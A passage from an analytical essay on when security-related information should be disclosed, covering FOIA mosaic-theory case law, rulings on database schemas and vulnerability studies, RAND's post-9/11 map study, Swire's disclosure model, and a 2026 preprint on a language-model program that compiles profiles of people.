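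The Third Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about the same policy two months later, in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*. The court found no established right to attend deportation hearings and was reluctant to question the officials' predictions. The Supreme Court declined to settle the disagreement.

The CIA won *Berman v. CIA* (2007) but did not get the blanket exemption it wanted. Larry Berman, a historian of the Vietnam War, had asked for two of the daily intelligence briefings that President Johnson received in the 1960s. The Ninth Circuit let the CIA withhold both because they could reveal intelligence sources and methods. But it refused to treat the daily briefing as an intelligence method in itself, which would have exempted every briefing regardless of its age or content. The CIA still had to justify each refusal, though the standard was so lenient that this may not have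 been much of a burden.

*Shapiro v. Department of Justice* concerned a harder problem for an agency, because the FBI was trying to hide a pattern in its own answers. In a few narrow circumstances, FOIA lets the FBI treat records as if the law did not apply to them. A person who asks for a file on a secret informant may then get the answer "No Records", the same answer the FBI gives when it has nothing. But FBI staff keep search slips and processing notes that show how they handled each request. Ryan Shapiro and the other plaintiffs asked for the slips and notes from almost a hundred earlier requests.

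A search slip could show that the FBI had found a file but answered the requester "No Records". If the FBI withheld only the slips that showed this, requesters could infer from each withholding that a file existed. The FBI therefore had a policy of withholding all search slips from the past 25 years for requests about investigations. Judge Randolph Moss rejected this policy in 2016 as inconsistent with FOIA.

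Moss (2017) recounts in *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice* that, at the hearing before his 2016 ruling, he asked whether the FBI had thought of a narrower way to deal with the problem. Its lawyer didn't know. In fact, the FBI had replaced the policy months earlier and was withholding processing documents only for requests that it had answered with "No Records" or with a refusal to confirm or deny that records existed. Moss did not let the FBI defend the new policy in general, because it had raised the defence so late, but he did let it make a case about the particular requests in the lawsuit.

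This time Moss ruled for the FBI, allowing it in 2017 to withhold the documents for 42 requests that it had answered with "No Records". The FBI relied on Exemption 7(E), which protects law enforcement techniques whose disclosure could help people break the law. The narrower policy still protects them, because a reader who sees that the FBI has withheld all 42 sets of documents can't tell which answers, if any, concealed a file. Unlike the old policy, it doesn't withhold documents about requests that the FBI had answered openly. However, the plaintiffs couldn't test all of the FBI's explanation, because Moss accepted one of its sworn statements in secret.

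Courts have set a similar limit outside national security. In *Arieff v. Department of the Navy*, a reporter asked how much of each prescription drug the Navy had supplied to the doctor's office that serves Congress. A 1982 Department of Justice summary reports that the trial court applied the jigsaw reasoning from *Halperin* and refused the request, because someone who knew what the drugs were for might learn about particular patients. On appeal in 1983, the D.C. Circuit held that a mere possibility of identifying patients was not enough to justify withholding the information. The inference depended on a reader knowing roughly which member of Congress had which symptoms, and a judge could assess how likely that was.

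### Can anyone test a mosaic claim?

Jaffer (2010) points out in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is undisputed as a description of the world, but becomes controversial when the government uses it to justify withholding records, silencing people or collecting information about them. The Purple Dragon survey showed that North Vietnam could have predicted air raids from unclassified notices, but this does little to show that the CIA's legal bills would have helped anyone find a covert operation.

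The best-known criticism is David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). The abstract, reprinted in freegovinfo.info's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, calls the theory "essentially valid" but objects to how agencies and courts have used it, especially after September 11. Pozen considers many mosaic claims unfalsifiable, too broad and easy to abuse, and wants judges to examine them more closely.

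The mosaic argument can be unfalsifiable, meaning that no evidence could count against it. Suppose an agency says that a record "could" help an adversary who has other information. If the judge can't see how, the agency can reply that the judge doesn't have the other information. If an earlier release of similar records did no visible harm, the agency can reply that the adversary may still lack the last piece. The Seventh Circuit went further in *Bassiouni v. CIA* (2004). As Schulhofer describes the decision, the court let the CIA withhold everything it had gathered from public sources, because a CIA reviewer "may miss some clue that foreign intelligence services would catch". On that reasoning, even the agency's own conclusion that a record is harmless would not be a reason to release it.

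The argument is also hard to limit. Almost any fact might be useful to someone who knows enough other facts, and each release adds to what they know. An agency could therefore cite the harmless records it released last year as a reason to withhold more harmless records this year.

Courts have good reason to defer to agencies, though, because the risk of releasing a record depends on what the adversary already has, and a judge usually sees only the record. For example, an agency that watches a foreign intelligence service may know that the service has stolen half of a network diagram and is looking for the rest. The requester doesn't know this, and the agency can't explain it in open court without revealing that it is watching the service. The Perlin article quotes a Justice Department guide that makes a similar point, that only national security officials can see "the whole picture". Wrongly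 withholding a record is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing one, because a court can order the release later but nobody can take back a record that is already out.

This is a strong reason to believe an agency about things it is in a position to know, such as what a particular adversary has collected, but a weak reason to accept a statement that contains no such facts. When the facts are too sensitive to publish, the agency can give them to the judge in secret, as the FBI did in *Shapiro*. Officials also don't always know what an adversary has. Purple Dragon began because American commanders could not explain how the enemy was getting its warnings.

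Officials also have reasons unrelated to expertise for withholding records. An agency can get into trouble for releasing harmful information but rarely does for withholding harmless information. Schulhofer describes a 2005 case in which a judge upheld the CIA's refusal to confirm or deny that records existed, despite worrying that the refusal was meant to conceal possible violations of law. The executive order forbids classifying information for that purpose, but the prohibition has little force if a judge who suspects an agency of violating it still defers to the agency.

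Schulhofer adds that releases under FOIA have caused no known damage to national security. This is only modest evidence that judges could safely be stricter with agencies, because they have rarely ordered a release over an agency's objection. He acknowledges that this restraint leaves the question open.

A judge can test a mosaic claim if the agency says what an adversary would conclude, what other information the adversary would need, why the adversary probably has it or could get it, and what damage would follow. The argument about message routes in *Halkin* met this standard quite well, but the one about legal fees in *Halperin* did not, because the court never identified the other leads. A 2016 amendment to FOIA supports asking for this much detail, since it allows an agency to withhold a record only if the agency "reasonably foresees" harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or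 if another law prohibits disclosure. Harm that is merely possible may not meet the "reasonably foresees" test. Perlin proposes that agencies also be required to report how probable the harm is. These estimates would be rough, but a judge could ask how an agency arrived at them and compare its predictions with one another.

### How often agencies win with weak explanations

Government agencies win most FOIA cases of every kind. Perlin cites a study by Paul Verkuil, who expected courts to uphold 40 to 50 percent of the agency decisions they review afresh, but found that they upheld 90 percent of FOIA refusals. The rate was still 89 percent without the cases about classified records, so fear of harming national security can't be the whole explanation. In another study she cites, requesters won at least part of what they wanted in only 6 of 163 trial court decisions in Washington about classified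 records between 1974 and 2012.

Agencies may win often because they are right, so high success rates don't prove that judges defer too much. Perlin therefore tested whether the quality of an agency's explanation affected the result. For federal decisions on Exemption 1 issued after the 2009 order, she used a random sample from the D.C. Circuit and all those she found elsewhere. She scored the agencies' sworn statements from 0 to 3 without looking at who had won. A statement that merely repeated the executive order scored 0, and one that described a concrete harm and explained how the release would cause it scored 3. When she was unsure, she gave the agency the benefit of the doubt. Ten Yale students also scored a random set of the statements, and their average for each one matched hers.

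| Quality of the agency's statement | Decisions | Agency upheld | No final ruling | Agency reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 (76%) | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 26 | 18 (69%) | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 (85%) | 4 | 2 |

Agencies won 16 of the 21 decisions in which their statements were clearly inadequate. Perlin found no statistically significant relationship between the quality of the statement and the outcome, even after accounting for factors such as the classification level and whether the judge had read the records. She concludes that most courts simply accept what the agency tells them.

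The first of these findings is more convincing than the second. Judges can ask an agency for more information, so they had little excuse for upholding so many refusals based on statements that failed the courts' own lenient standard. But the sample is too small to show that the quality of a statement makes no difference to the outcome. Agencies won 9 percentage points more often with clearly adequate statements than with clearly inadequate ones. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for that gap runs from −12 to +30 points, so good explanations might help a lot or not at all.

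Perlin also counted several rulings in the same lawsuit separately, so the decisions were not fully independent. She gave high scores to agencies that submitted secret statements, which she could not read. She did not separate mosaic arguments from other reasons for secrecy, so the study can't show whether judges are especially lenient about mosaic arguments. Still, 39 percent of the statements were clearly adequate, which undermines one common complaint.

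The study also could not show how many of the withheld records were dangerous, because somebody would have to read them. Someone did read withheld records in a lawsuit that the *Washington Post* brought over the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The case covered 2,000 documents and 14,000 pages, and the court took the unusual step of appointing an outside expert to review a sample. The expert found possible problems, and the Defense Department reconsidered and released many documents. According to Perlin, one of them was the text of an Associated Press news report. In its statements to the court, the department had not mentioned that it was withholding a published article.

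### A secret threshold for AI models

*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes a June 2026 order that sets up a voluntary process for assessing AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. The government will classify the benchmarking process, and the director of the NSA will decide which models cross the threshold. Hickok accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but objects that the public can't use information requests to obtain the criteria or the results.

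The results raise a different question from the criteria. An agency that refused to release even a list of the models that had crossed the threshold could make a specific mosaic argument, because developers publish their models' scores on public cyber tests. If every listed model had scored above 70 on one of those tests and every unlisted model that the government had assessed had scored below 60, a reader could estimate that the secret threshold corresponds to a score between 60 and 70. A judge could check whether the public scores actually divide the models this way. The agency would still have to explain what an adversary could do with the estimate.

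## Court rulings on records that describe security weaknesses

Many records that would help an attacker are not classified. A map of an ammunition depot or a consultant's report on an agency's network, for example, may not meet the executive order's standards for classification. To withhold such a record, an agency needs another exemption, and for thirty years agencies relied on one that, read literally, covers personnel matters.

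### How agencies lost their usual exemption

Glen Scott Milner lived near Indian Island in Washington State, where the Navy stores non-nuclear explosives. He asked the Navy for its explosives safety data in 2003 and 2004, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court rules against government in Freedom of Information case* (2011). These data and maps set minimum distances between stored explosives and other things. A neighbour could use them to see how far an explosion might reach, but an attacker could use them to locate the explosives and, because larger stores need larger distances, estimate how much is there.

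The Navy released most of the documents but withheld the maps and data under Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". Unredacted's *The Supreme Court* (2011) explains that courts and agencies had come to read this exemption in two ways. "Low 2" covered human resources files, and "High 2" covered records that might help people get around the law.

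In March 2011 the Supreme Court rejected the "High 2" reading of Exemption 2 by 8 votes to 1, as SCOTUSblog's *Milner v. Department of the Navy* records. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "Low 2 is all of 2". In *Milner v. Department of Navy*, the Court accepted that the Navy had a strong security interest in withholding the maps, but that interest didn't make them personnel records. The Court pointed the government to Exemption 1 for classified records, Exemption 3 for records that another statute protects, and Exemption 7 for law enforcement records. The Justice Department's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner* advised agencies on the same alternatives.

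### What agencies use instead

Exemption 7 applies only to information "compiled for law enforcement purposes". Part 7(E) lets an agency withhold techniques, procedures or guidelines for investigations and prosecutions if releasing them "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". The D.C. Circuit has set a low bar for showing the risk. An agency must explain logically how a release might create that risk, but need not show that an attack is likely.

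Part 7(F) covers law enforcement information that could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or physical safety. In 2014, the D.C. Circuit applied it to maps of the land that would flood if a dam on the Mexican border failed, since a terrorist could use them to pick a target. The provision fits records about dams and explosives better than records about databases, because few data breaches put anyone in physical danger.

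At the end of 2011, Congress enacted 10 U.S.C. 130e, which works through Exemption 3. It allows the Secretary of Defense to withhold unclassified information that would reveal vulnerabilities in the Defense Department's critical infrastructure if exploiting them is likely to cause significant disruption or damage. The definition expressly includes vulnerability assessments and explosives safety information, so it covers the kind of record that Milner wanted.

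Section 130e also requires the department to determine in writing that the public interest in releasing the information does not outweigh the interest in withholding it. Exemption 7(E) has no public interest test, so an agency that shows a sufficient risk of hacking can withhold a record however much the public would gain from reading it. But under section 130e, the department that wants to withhold the information is also the first to weigh these interests.

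### A study of the Federal Election Commission's weaknesses

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces US campaign finance law. The Center for Public Integrity (2016), a non-profit news organisation, reported that Chinese hackers had broken into the commission's computers. The commission then paid a contractor to look for weaknesses in its systems and recommend repairs. In July 2015 Dave Levinthal, one of the Center's journalists, asked for the resulting 44-page study. The commission released more than 1,450 pages of emails and other records that mentioned the study, but withheld the study itself.

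In *Levinthal v. Federal Election Commission* (2016), heard in the federal trial court in Washington, the commission's evidence was a sworn statement from its chief information officer, Alec Palmer. He called the study a "blueprint" to its networks and said hackers could use it to bypass the commission's protections, then read investigation files or alter the campaign finance data on its public website. He also said his office had gone through the study line by line and found nothing it could safely release.

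The requesters offered no expert of their own. Their first response disputed none of the facts in the commission's statement, and a fuller response came too late for the judge, Amit Mehta, to consider. On Exemption 7(E), they argued mainly that the commission had not compiled the study for law enforcement purposes, because the study was not part of any investigation. Mehta disagreed, reasoning that the commission keeps subpoenas and investigation reports on its network, so a study of how to protect the network serves law enforcement. He treated the rest of the exemption, including the risk of hacking, as conceded.

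The requesters made one good factual point, that the commission had not shown that the weaknesses still existed. The contractor had started work in the 2014 fiscal year, and the ruling came in November 2016. Mehta called this argument a "nonstarter", reasoning that Palmer's statement showed a present threat. But the passages he quoted describe what a hacker could do with the study, and none identifies which weaknesses the commission had yet to fix. Mehta ruled for the commission and also agreed that it could withhold the study under Exemption 5, which protects an agency's internal deliberations.

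The FEC study is the record in these cases most similar to an audit of a laboratory's weight security. The ruling gives agencies a useful precedent for withholding such a study in full, but it is weak evidence that releasing the study would have been dangerous, because nobody tested Palmer's account.

### Fifteen years over the structure of a database

An expert did test the agency's account in a much longer case before the same judge. Susan Long and David Burnham run a research centre at Syracuse University that publishes data on federal law enforcement. In October 2010 they asked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the documentation of two databases. One held ICE's records of arrests, detentions and deportations, and the other held a subset used for reports. They wanted the names of the tables and fields, the meanings of the codes, and the schemas, which show how the tables connect.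 They did not ask for anyone's personal records in these requests.

In *Long v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2015), ICE had released 97 redacted pages and withheld the rest. It claimed that the documentation would help someone carry out an SQL injection attack, in which a hacker types database commands into a website's search box or similar field and a badly designed site passes them to the database. An ICE security specialist said the requesters wanted "the exact information" such an attacker would need.

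The requesters' expert, Paul Clark, who ran a computer security company, replied that an SQL injection attack needs a way in from outside and that neither database had a public website. ICE cited the 2014 attack on Home Depot, a chain of hardware shops. Clark pointed out that those hackers got in through the tills, which ICE doesn't have. At the hearing, ICE's lawyer couldn't name any SQL injection attack that had succeeded without a public access point.

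Mehta agreed with ICE that "circumvention of the law" includes breaking into a database, rejecting the requesters' argument that it meant only evading the laws that ICE enforces. But he found that ICE had not shown that releasing the documentation would increase the risk of the attack it described. He wrote that judges are not cyber specialists and should not dismiss such a risk, but that they must also make sure an agency isn't "manufacturing an artificial risk". He gave ICE another chance to produce evidence.

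ICE also invoked Exemption 3, citing the federal information security statute. The argument failed because a statute passed after 2009 must expressly cite Exemption 3 to qualify, and the current version of the information security statute doesn't.

ICE argued this time that knowledge of the databases would help hackers write convincing emails to its staff. In *Long v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2017), Mehta still found a "logical gap", because ICE had not explained how anyone would then reach the databases. The requesters also argued for the first time that ICE had already released the same kinds of information. Long swore that ICE had given it to her centre on more than a hundred occasions since 2008, often after a formal appeal, and had sent the equivalent of thousands of pages in early 2017, during the lawsuit. ICE said the earlier releases were inadvertent.

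Judge Mehta did not hold one mistaken release against ICE, since an agency may change its mind about a risk. But years of similar releases made ICE's claims about the risk harder to believe. He ordered a hearing with live witnesses, which is rare in FOIA cases.

At the two-day hearing in May 2018, an ICE official, Tadgh Smith, finally explained that people could reach the databases remotely through a protected internet connection. A hacker who got through that connection and ICE's other defences could use the schemas to build a copy of the database and practise on it before the real attack, which would then be quicker and harder to notice. Smith gave some of his evidence in secret, without the requesters present.

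Clark thought a break-in was unlikely, but he had assumed the databases were not especially valuable to an attacker, and he admitted he did not know how sensitive some of their contents were. He also conceded that the schemas would save a hacker a little time, "a matter of a couple queries".

In *Long v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2020), Judge Mehta ruled that ICE could withhold the schemas. ICE had to prove disputed facts by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they were more likely true than not, but it had to prove only that a release might create a risk. The small saving of time that Clark described was enough. Mehta compared the schemas to a museum map that shows thieves where the motion sensors are but not how to get in. Clark had also not answered Smith's point that a hacker could hide the traces of an attack.

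The ruling did not extend to everything else. Smith had admitted that ICE could safely release some codes and field names, but later said that under "defense in depth", ICE's policy of layering its protections, any detail could help an attacker. This is a mosaic argument that doesn't identify what other information the attacker would combine with the detail, and Mehta did not accept it as a separate reason for withholding. He wrote that its "mandate of virtually limitless non-disclosure is incompatible with FOIA". He also rejected the argument about deceptive emails as circular, because ICE had said that the information was dangerous since it wasn't public, when the question was whether it should be public.

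Judge Mehta ordered ICE to separate the harmless details from the dangerous ones. Public Citizen, which represented the requesters, says in its account of the case, *Long v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (2014)*, that ICE proposed a review that would have taken more than 66 years. In 2021 Mehta ordered ICE to produce lists of the fields and codes with limited redactions, which the two sides then disputed.

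The requesters compared the redacted lists with older schemas and with ICE's answers to other requests, and worked out what many of the redactions hid. They concluded that ICE had blacked out the initials of the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which no longer exists, and a column of federal courts' web addresses. ICE would neither confirm nor deny this, and Mehta noted that it could have shown him the sensitive details privately but chose not to.

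His next ruling, *Long v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2025), came in December of that year and went through the redactions by type:

| What ICE had redacted | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and data types of the fields that link tables | ICE may withhold | ICE explained how they reveal the database's structure |
| Plain-English names of those fields | ICE must release | ICE gave no specific explanation and had apparently released some of the names elsewhere |
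| Fields whose codes a separate table explains | ICE must release | Its own witness had said that some of them don't link tables |
| How ICE's databases connect to other active law enforcement databases | ICE may withhold | The connections are not public, even where the databases are |
| References to defunct databases | ICE must release | They reveal nothing about a system still in use |

The ruling on connections shows that an agency can win a mosaic argument even when some of the facts are public. The public already knew that several agencies share a fingerprint database called IDENT. ICE said it was protecting non-public details of how IDENT connects to ICE's own systems, which would help a hacker move from one system to another. ICE could identify what an attacker would learn from the redacted words, and Mehta accepted the argument.

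### When judges asked for a specific path

In *Levinthal*, the FEC won on deference and an uncontested statement. In *Long*, Mehta twice denied ICE summary judgment on the database documentation before it explained how an attacker would get from the record to the harm. He decided both cases under the same exemption, so a difference between judges can't explain the contrast. The FEC's study was also more obviously dangerous than a list of field names because it described actual weaknesses. But the biggest difference was probably that Clark's objections forced ICE to replace a general warning with an account that could be checked.

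Mehta still deferred to ICE to some extent after it gave that account. He gave Smith's view of the risk some extra weight because Smith had access to information that Clark did not, and Mehta relied partly on testimony that Clark never heard. Another judge in the same court, Dabney Friedrich, also accepted that the main database's schema would help hackers, according to the Justice Department's summary of her ruling, *BuzzFeed Inc. v. DHS* (2022). A requester who can afford an expert and fifteen years of litigation may win the less sensitive parts of a record, but probably not the part an attacker would most want.

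Under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000, a public body can refuse a request if disclosure would be likely to prejudice the prevention of crime, or if safeguarding national security requires refusal. In either case, it must normally also show that the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. The Information Commissioner, who hears complaints about refusals, accepts in principle that a body can point to other available information when arguing that a release would do harm. Under the public interest test, the FEC would have had to weigh the danger of publishing its study against voters' interest in knowing whether it had repaired systems that hackers had already entered. A British body might still be justified in withholding such a study, especially while the weaknesses remained unfixed.

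### Findings about a private AI laboratory

None of these rulings concerned an agency's findings about a private AI laboratory, so how the exemptions would apply to such findings has to be inferred. Exemption 4 most clearly fits confidential business information that a laboratory hands over, but it covers only information "obtained from a person", so an agency's own test results might fall outside it unless they revealed what the laboratory had supplied. Exemption 5 could protect draft findings and recommendations. Exemption 7(E) would suit an FBI file on an attempted theft of model weights, but a testing body such as CAISI would have trouble using it because a laboratory's network, unlike the FEC's, is not a tool of law enforcement. Exemption 7(F) has the same law enforcement threshold and would also require a convincing link between the release and danger to someone's life or safety. Exemption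 1 would apply only if officials had properly classified the findings. Under Exemption 3, section 130e might cover systems that a laboratory runs for the Defense Department, and a 2002 law protects some critical infrastructure information that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security. An ordinary evaluation of a laboratory's commercial systems could fall outside both.

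## How much a disclosure adds to what an attacker can already learn

An agency can often withhold a record by explaining how its release might do harm, and it rarely has to estimate how much harm the release would add. In the *Long* litigation, ICE won on the database schemas because releasing them could save a hacker a little time. Anyone deciding whether to publish a security finding needs a better estimate of the risk it adds.

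### Four questions about a disclosure

Added risk compares what would happen after a release with what would happen without it. Four questions help to estimate it and to decide whether it is worth taking:

1. Would the fact help someone carry out an attack?
2. Is it unavailable elsewhere?
3. Will it stay true long enough for an attacker to use it?
4. Would releasing it also help the people who defend the system or oversee it?

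The first three can go into a rough formula:

added chance of a successful attack = u × (1 − q) × s

Publishing a fact adds u × (1 − q) × s to an attacker's chance of success, where u is how much knowing the fact would raise that chance, q is the chance that the attacker would learn it anyway, and s is the chance that it is still true when the attack comes. Suppose a fact would raise the chance of success from 10 to 18 percent, so u is 8 percentage points. If the attacker has a 75 percent chance of learning it anyway, and there is a 50 percent chance that the organisation fixes the weakness before the attack, publishing the fact adds 1 percentage point. The publisher then has to multiply that increase by the damage a successful attack would do and weigh the result against the benefits of release.

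Because the terms multiply, an agency can't show that a disclosure adds much risk just by showing that the fact would be useful to an attacker. If q is close to 1 or s is close to 0, disclosing even a very useful fact adds almost no risk.

The numbers differ between attackers and change over time. A foreign intelligence service with an informer inside a company may already know most of what an auditor would publish, while a criminal gang may know none of it but lack the skill to use it. The auditor's report on the numbered systems became useful to an attacker only when the contractor's diagram appeared. So an estimate of u has to assume that the attacker has everything else that is public, and has to be redone when something new comes out. An official release can also help an attacker who already suspects the truth, by confirming it or saving time.

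Some facts stay true much longer than others. A data centre's address may stay accurate for decades, but a guard rota may be out of date after a week. The judge in the FEC case ruled at least two years after the contractor started work, so the commission may have fixed some of the weaknesses by then.

Time also matters because secrets tend to get out. Fenster (2014), in *The Implausibility of Secrecy*, argues that US government information escapes through leaks, mistakes and open sources, and that even extraordinary precautions often delay disclosure rather than prevent it. He can study only secrets that came out, so his cases can't show what share of all secrets do. The NSA's warrantless surveillance programme stayed secret from 2002 until the *New York Times* reported it in 2005. Three years would be long enough to fix most software flaws, so a delay may be all the protection needed for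 a weakness that somebody is repairing, though it is worth much less for one that nobody intends to fix.

### Public maps after September 11

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, US agencies removed maps, aerial images and other geographic data from public view. They had to decide quickly, with little guidance. RAND's 2004 study *Mapping the Risks* came out of a request by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, working with the US Geological Survey, for a more systematic way to make these decisions.

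The researchers proposed three filters for deciding whether to restrict information. An official first asks whether the information would help an attacker choose a target or plan an attack. If so, the official asks whether an attacker could get it from another source or by looking at the site. The official applies the third filter only to information that is both useful to an attacker and hard to get elsewhere, weighing the security gained by restricting it against the harm to everyone else who uses it.

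The researchers worked through hypothetical attacks on infrastructure, military sites and cultural landmarks to learn what attackers need. They then searched more than 5,000 federal websites.

| What RAND looked for | What it found |
|---|---|
| Federal programmes, offices and initiatives publishing geographic information | 465, at 30 agencies and departments |
| Datasets it examined closely | 629 |
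| Potentially useful to an attacker | Fewer than 6% (at most 37) |
| Potentially useful and not readily available elsewhere | Fewer than 1% (at most 6) |
| Essential to an attack | None |

The researchers picked the 629 datasets that looked most likely to contain sensitive information, so the share among all federal datasets was probably even lower. By the time of the study, agencies had withdrawn or password-protected the few datasets that were both useful and unique.

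One case study concerned the Houchin oil platform, off the coast of California. The federal Minerals Management Service showed the platform's position on a website, but a nautical chart from another publisher and a Santa Barbara County map showed it too, so removing the federal map would not have made the platform harder to find. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), a short version of the study, points out that the boating, fishing and oil industries need accurate charts.

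These percentages are reassuring about maps but don't apply to security findings. RAND found plenty of information for choosing a target but little for planning an attack, which requires recent details such as a site's internal layout, weaknesses and security practices. A security finding is usually planning information. RAND recommended looking more closely at public sources of planning information and at anything that reveals a little-known weak point, such as a choke point in a power grid.

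The study also doesn't show that the mosaic effect is rare. The researchers acknowledged that an attacker might combine pieces that look harmless separately, but they excluded sensitive information that someone might create by combining diverse sources. They applied their filters to one dataset at a time, so a dataset that reveals nothing alone but a great deal when combined with another would fail the usefulness test at the first step. They insisted that anyone worried about such pieces should consider how an attacker would use them, which is close to what the stricter judges have asked of agencies.

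The uniqueness test also has a weakness, because some of the alternative sources RAND found had copied their data from federal agencies. If every publisher keeps a sensitive map online because the others have it, nobody will take it down, even though they could have protected it by acting together. But once copies have spread, an agency that removes only its own version mostly inconveniences its users.

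A check of what is already public about a company has to include records that few people think of as publications. When a company signs up for an online service, the vendor often asks it to prove that it owns its web address by adding a code to the domain name system, the internet's public address book. Al Ameen collected these codes and related entries for Apple and Palantir, and they identified 13 of Apple's vendors and 23 of Palantir's. None of these vendors appeared in the text he had gathered about either company. Public logs of website security certificates also listed 483 numbered server names for one Palantir service, up from 38 in October 2023. An auditor who blacked out a vendor's name might therefore be hiding something that anyone could look up in a minute, although they couldn't learn from the name alone what the company uses the vendor for.

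### When openness helps defenders

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), by the law professor Peter Swire, tries to explain when computer security experts are right that "there is no security through obscurity" and when the military tradition is right that "loose lips sink ships." Swire compared the two slogans in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), his message announcing the paper to a mailing list about software flaws.

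His model asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The answers are only "high" or "low", which gives four cases:

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Publishing the code of a widely used program fits the open source case if many people will look for flaws and fix them, and if attackers could have found the flaws anyway by testing their own copies. A convoy's route fits the military case, since the enemy can't easily discover it and publishing it brings no offers of help. Information sharing is harder to classify, because a warning about a new kind of attack may help thousands of companies protect themselves but also teach other criminals how to carry out the attack.

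Swire asks why hiding a defence tends to work worse for computers than for convoys. A hidden defence is most effective the first time someone attacks it. After that, its value depends on how many attacks follow, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they tell one another, and whether the defender changes the defence between attacks. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) highlights his example of surveillance, where secrecy greatly helps the eavesdropper.

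Suppose each attack has a 5 percent chance of revealing a hidden defence. After three attacks, there is still an 86 percent chance that nobody has discovered it. After a hundred, the chance is less than 1 percent. Attackers can try a popular program a hundred times in an afternoon without anyone noticing, so its designers gain little by hiding how it works. A thief who wants to bribe an employee can't make a hundred attempts, because the first employee to refuse might call the police. So a company can have good reason to be open about how its software works while keeping secret which employees hold the keys.

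A company may also keep a finding secret to beat competitors, which Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats as a separate motive from security. If a company says it is withholding a finding for security but disclosure would add little risk, that undermines its stated reason, though it may still have a commercial one.

The case for openness is older than computers. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy steals its design. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "The enemy knows the system being used." In a well-designed cipher, only the key has to stay secret, and it is short and easy to replace.

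Kerckhoffs's principle tells engineers to design a system on the assumption that attackers know how it works. It doesn't require organisations to publish everything about their defences, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that hiding a good design may make an attacker's job harder. They object to relying on secrecy, because doing so gives defenders a false sense of security and leaves flaws in place for someone else to find. They also write that the modern preference for transparency doesn't require disclosing every detail.

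For an organisation, the principle means planning for attackers who know its suppliers, its network design and its security rules. If managers say publishing an outline of the design would be disastrous, the design is probably too weak, since any former employee could describe it. This is a strong argument against treating general descriptions as dangerous.

The principle that a security design should still work when attackers know about it is a much weaker argument for publishing current failures than for publishing designs. A rule that two people must approve every copy of a sensitive file is part of a design. A report that the approval process is broken is more like a key, because it gives an attacker a way in until the process is repaired. That repair can take months, whereas replacing a key may take minutes.

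Outsiders also can't improve an organisation's defences the way they improve a cipher. Anyone may try to break a published cipher at home, but testing a company's network without permission is a crime in many countries. Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that even for open source software, openness helps only if people study the code and developers fix the bugs promptly. Only a company's own staff and contractors can repair its network, so an auditor who reports a flaw to them privately gets most of the technical benefit. Publication adds pressure to make the repair and informs the people who would suffer without it. Those benefits can be large, but readers can usually apply that pressure without the technical details.

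### Company disclosures and later breaches

US-listed companies describe their main risks in annual reports, so researchers can study whether those that disclose more about their security later suffer more attacks.

Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013), in *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors*, trained a program to classify companies by whether the media later reported a breach, using the wording of their security risk disclosures. It was right about 77 percent of the time, which is no better than always predicting "no breach" if 77 percent of the companies in the sample had none reported. Companies that wrote about measures to reduce their risks were less likely to have a breach reported later.

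In *Trade Secrets and Cyber Security Breaches*, Ettredge, Guo and Li (2018) found that companies that mentioned having trade secrets in their annual reports were more likely to suffer a breach afterwards than companies that didn't. In *Cybersecurity Risk*, Florackis, Louca, Michaely and Weber (2023) compared the disclosures of companies that hackers had attacked with those of other companies, and used the differences to score all US-listed firms. The scores predicted future attacks.

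These results are consistent with disclosures attracting attackers, but several other explanations fit them equally well. A company with valuable trade secrets is more likely to mention them and also more likely to be a target, whether or not attackers read its annual report. Managers who know their systems are weak may warn investors because they expect a breach. A company that is careful about disclosure may also be better at detecting breaches and more willing to admit to them, which would raise its count of reported breaches even if it were attacked no more often. Researchers can adjust for a company's size and industry, but not for information that only its managers have.

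A better test would use a rule that made some companies disclose more while similar companies disclosed as much as before. If breaches then rose only among the companies under the rule, disclosure would be the most likely cause, unless the rule also made them report more of their breaches. The test would still miss thefts that nobody noticed.

The statements in these studies are also much vaguer than an auditor's findings. "We rely on trade secrets" might help a thief choose a target, but it wouldn't help anyone break in. The studies therefore provide little evidence about the added risk of releasing specific findings. Companies that described their risk-reducing measures had fewer reported breaches, which is mildly encouraging for openness, but this is probably because those companies had better defences.

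### What language models change

Language models can now both search for scattered facts and read them. In *Profiling for Pennies*, a preprint from May 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues built a program that investigates people. Given a person's full name and their employer or university, the program uses a language model to write search queries, discard results that look irrelevant, and record facts from the rest. It then writes new queries to fill gaps in the profile and repeats the process, correcting earlier entries as it goes.

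The first test was on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and human experts did the same task. A second group of 30 volunteers, from more varied backgrounds, checked the facts about themselves.

| Who searched | Facts per person | Accurate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Program using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Program using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
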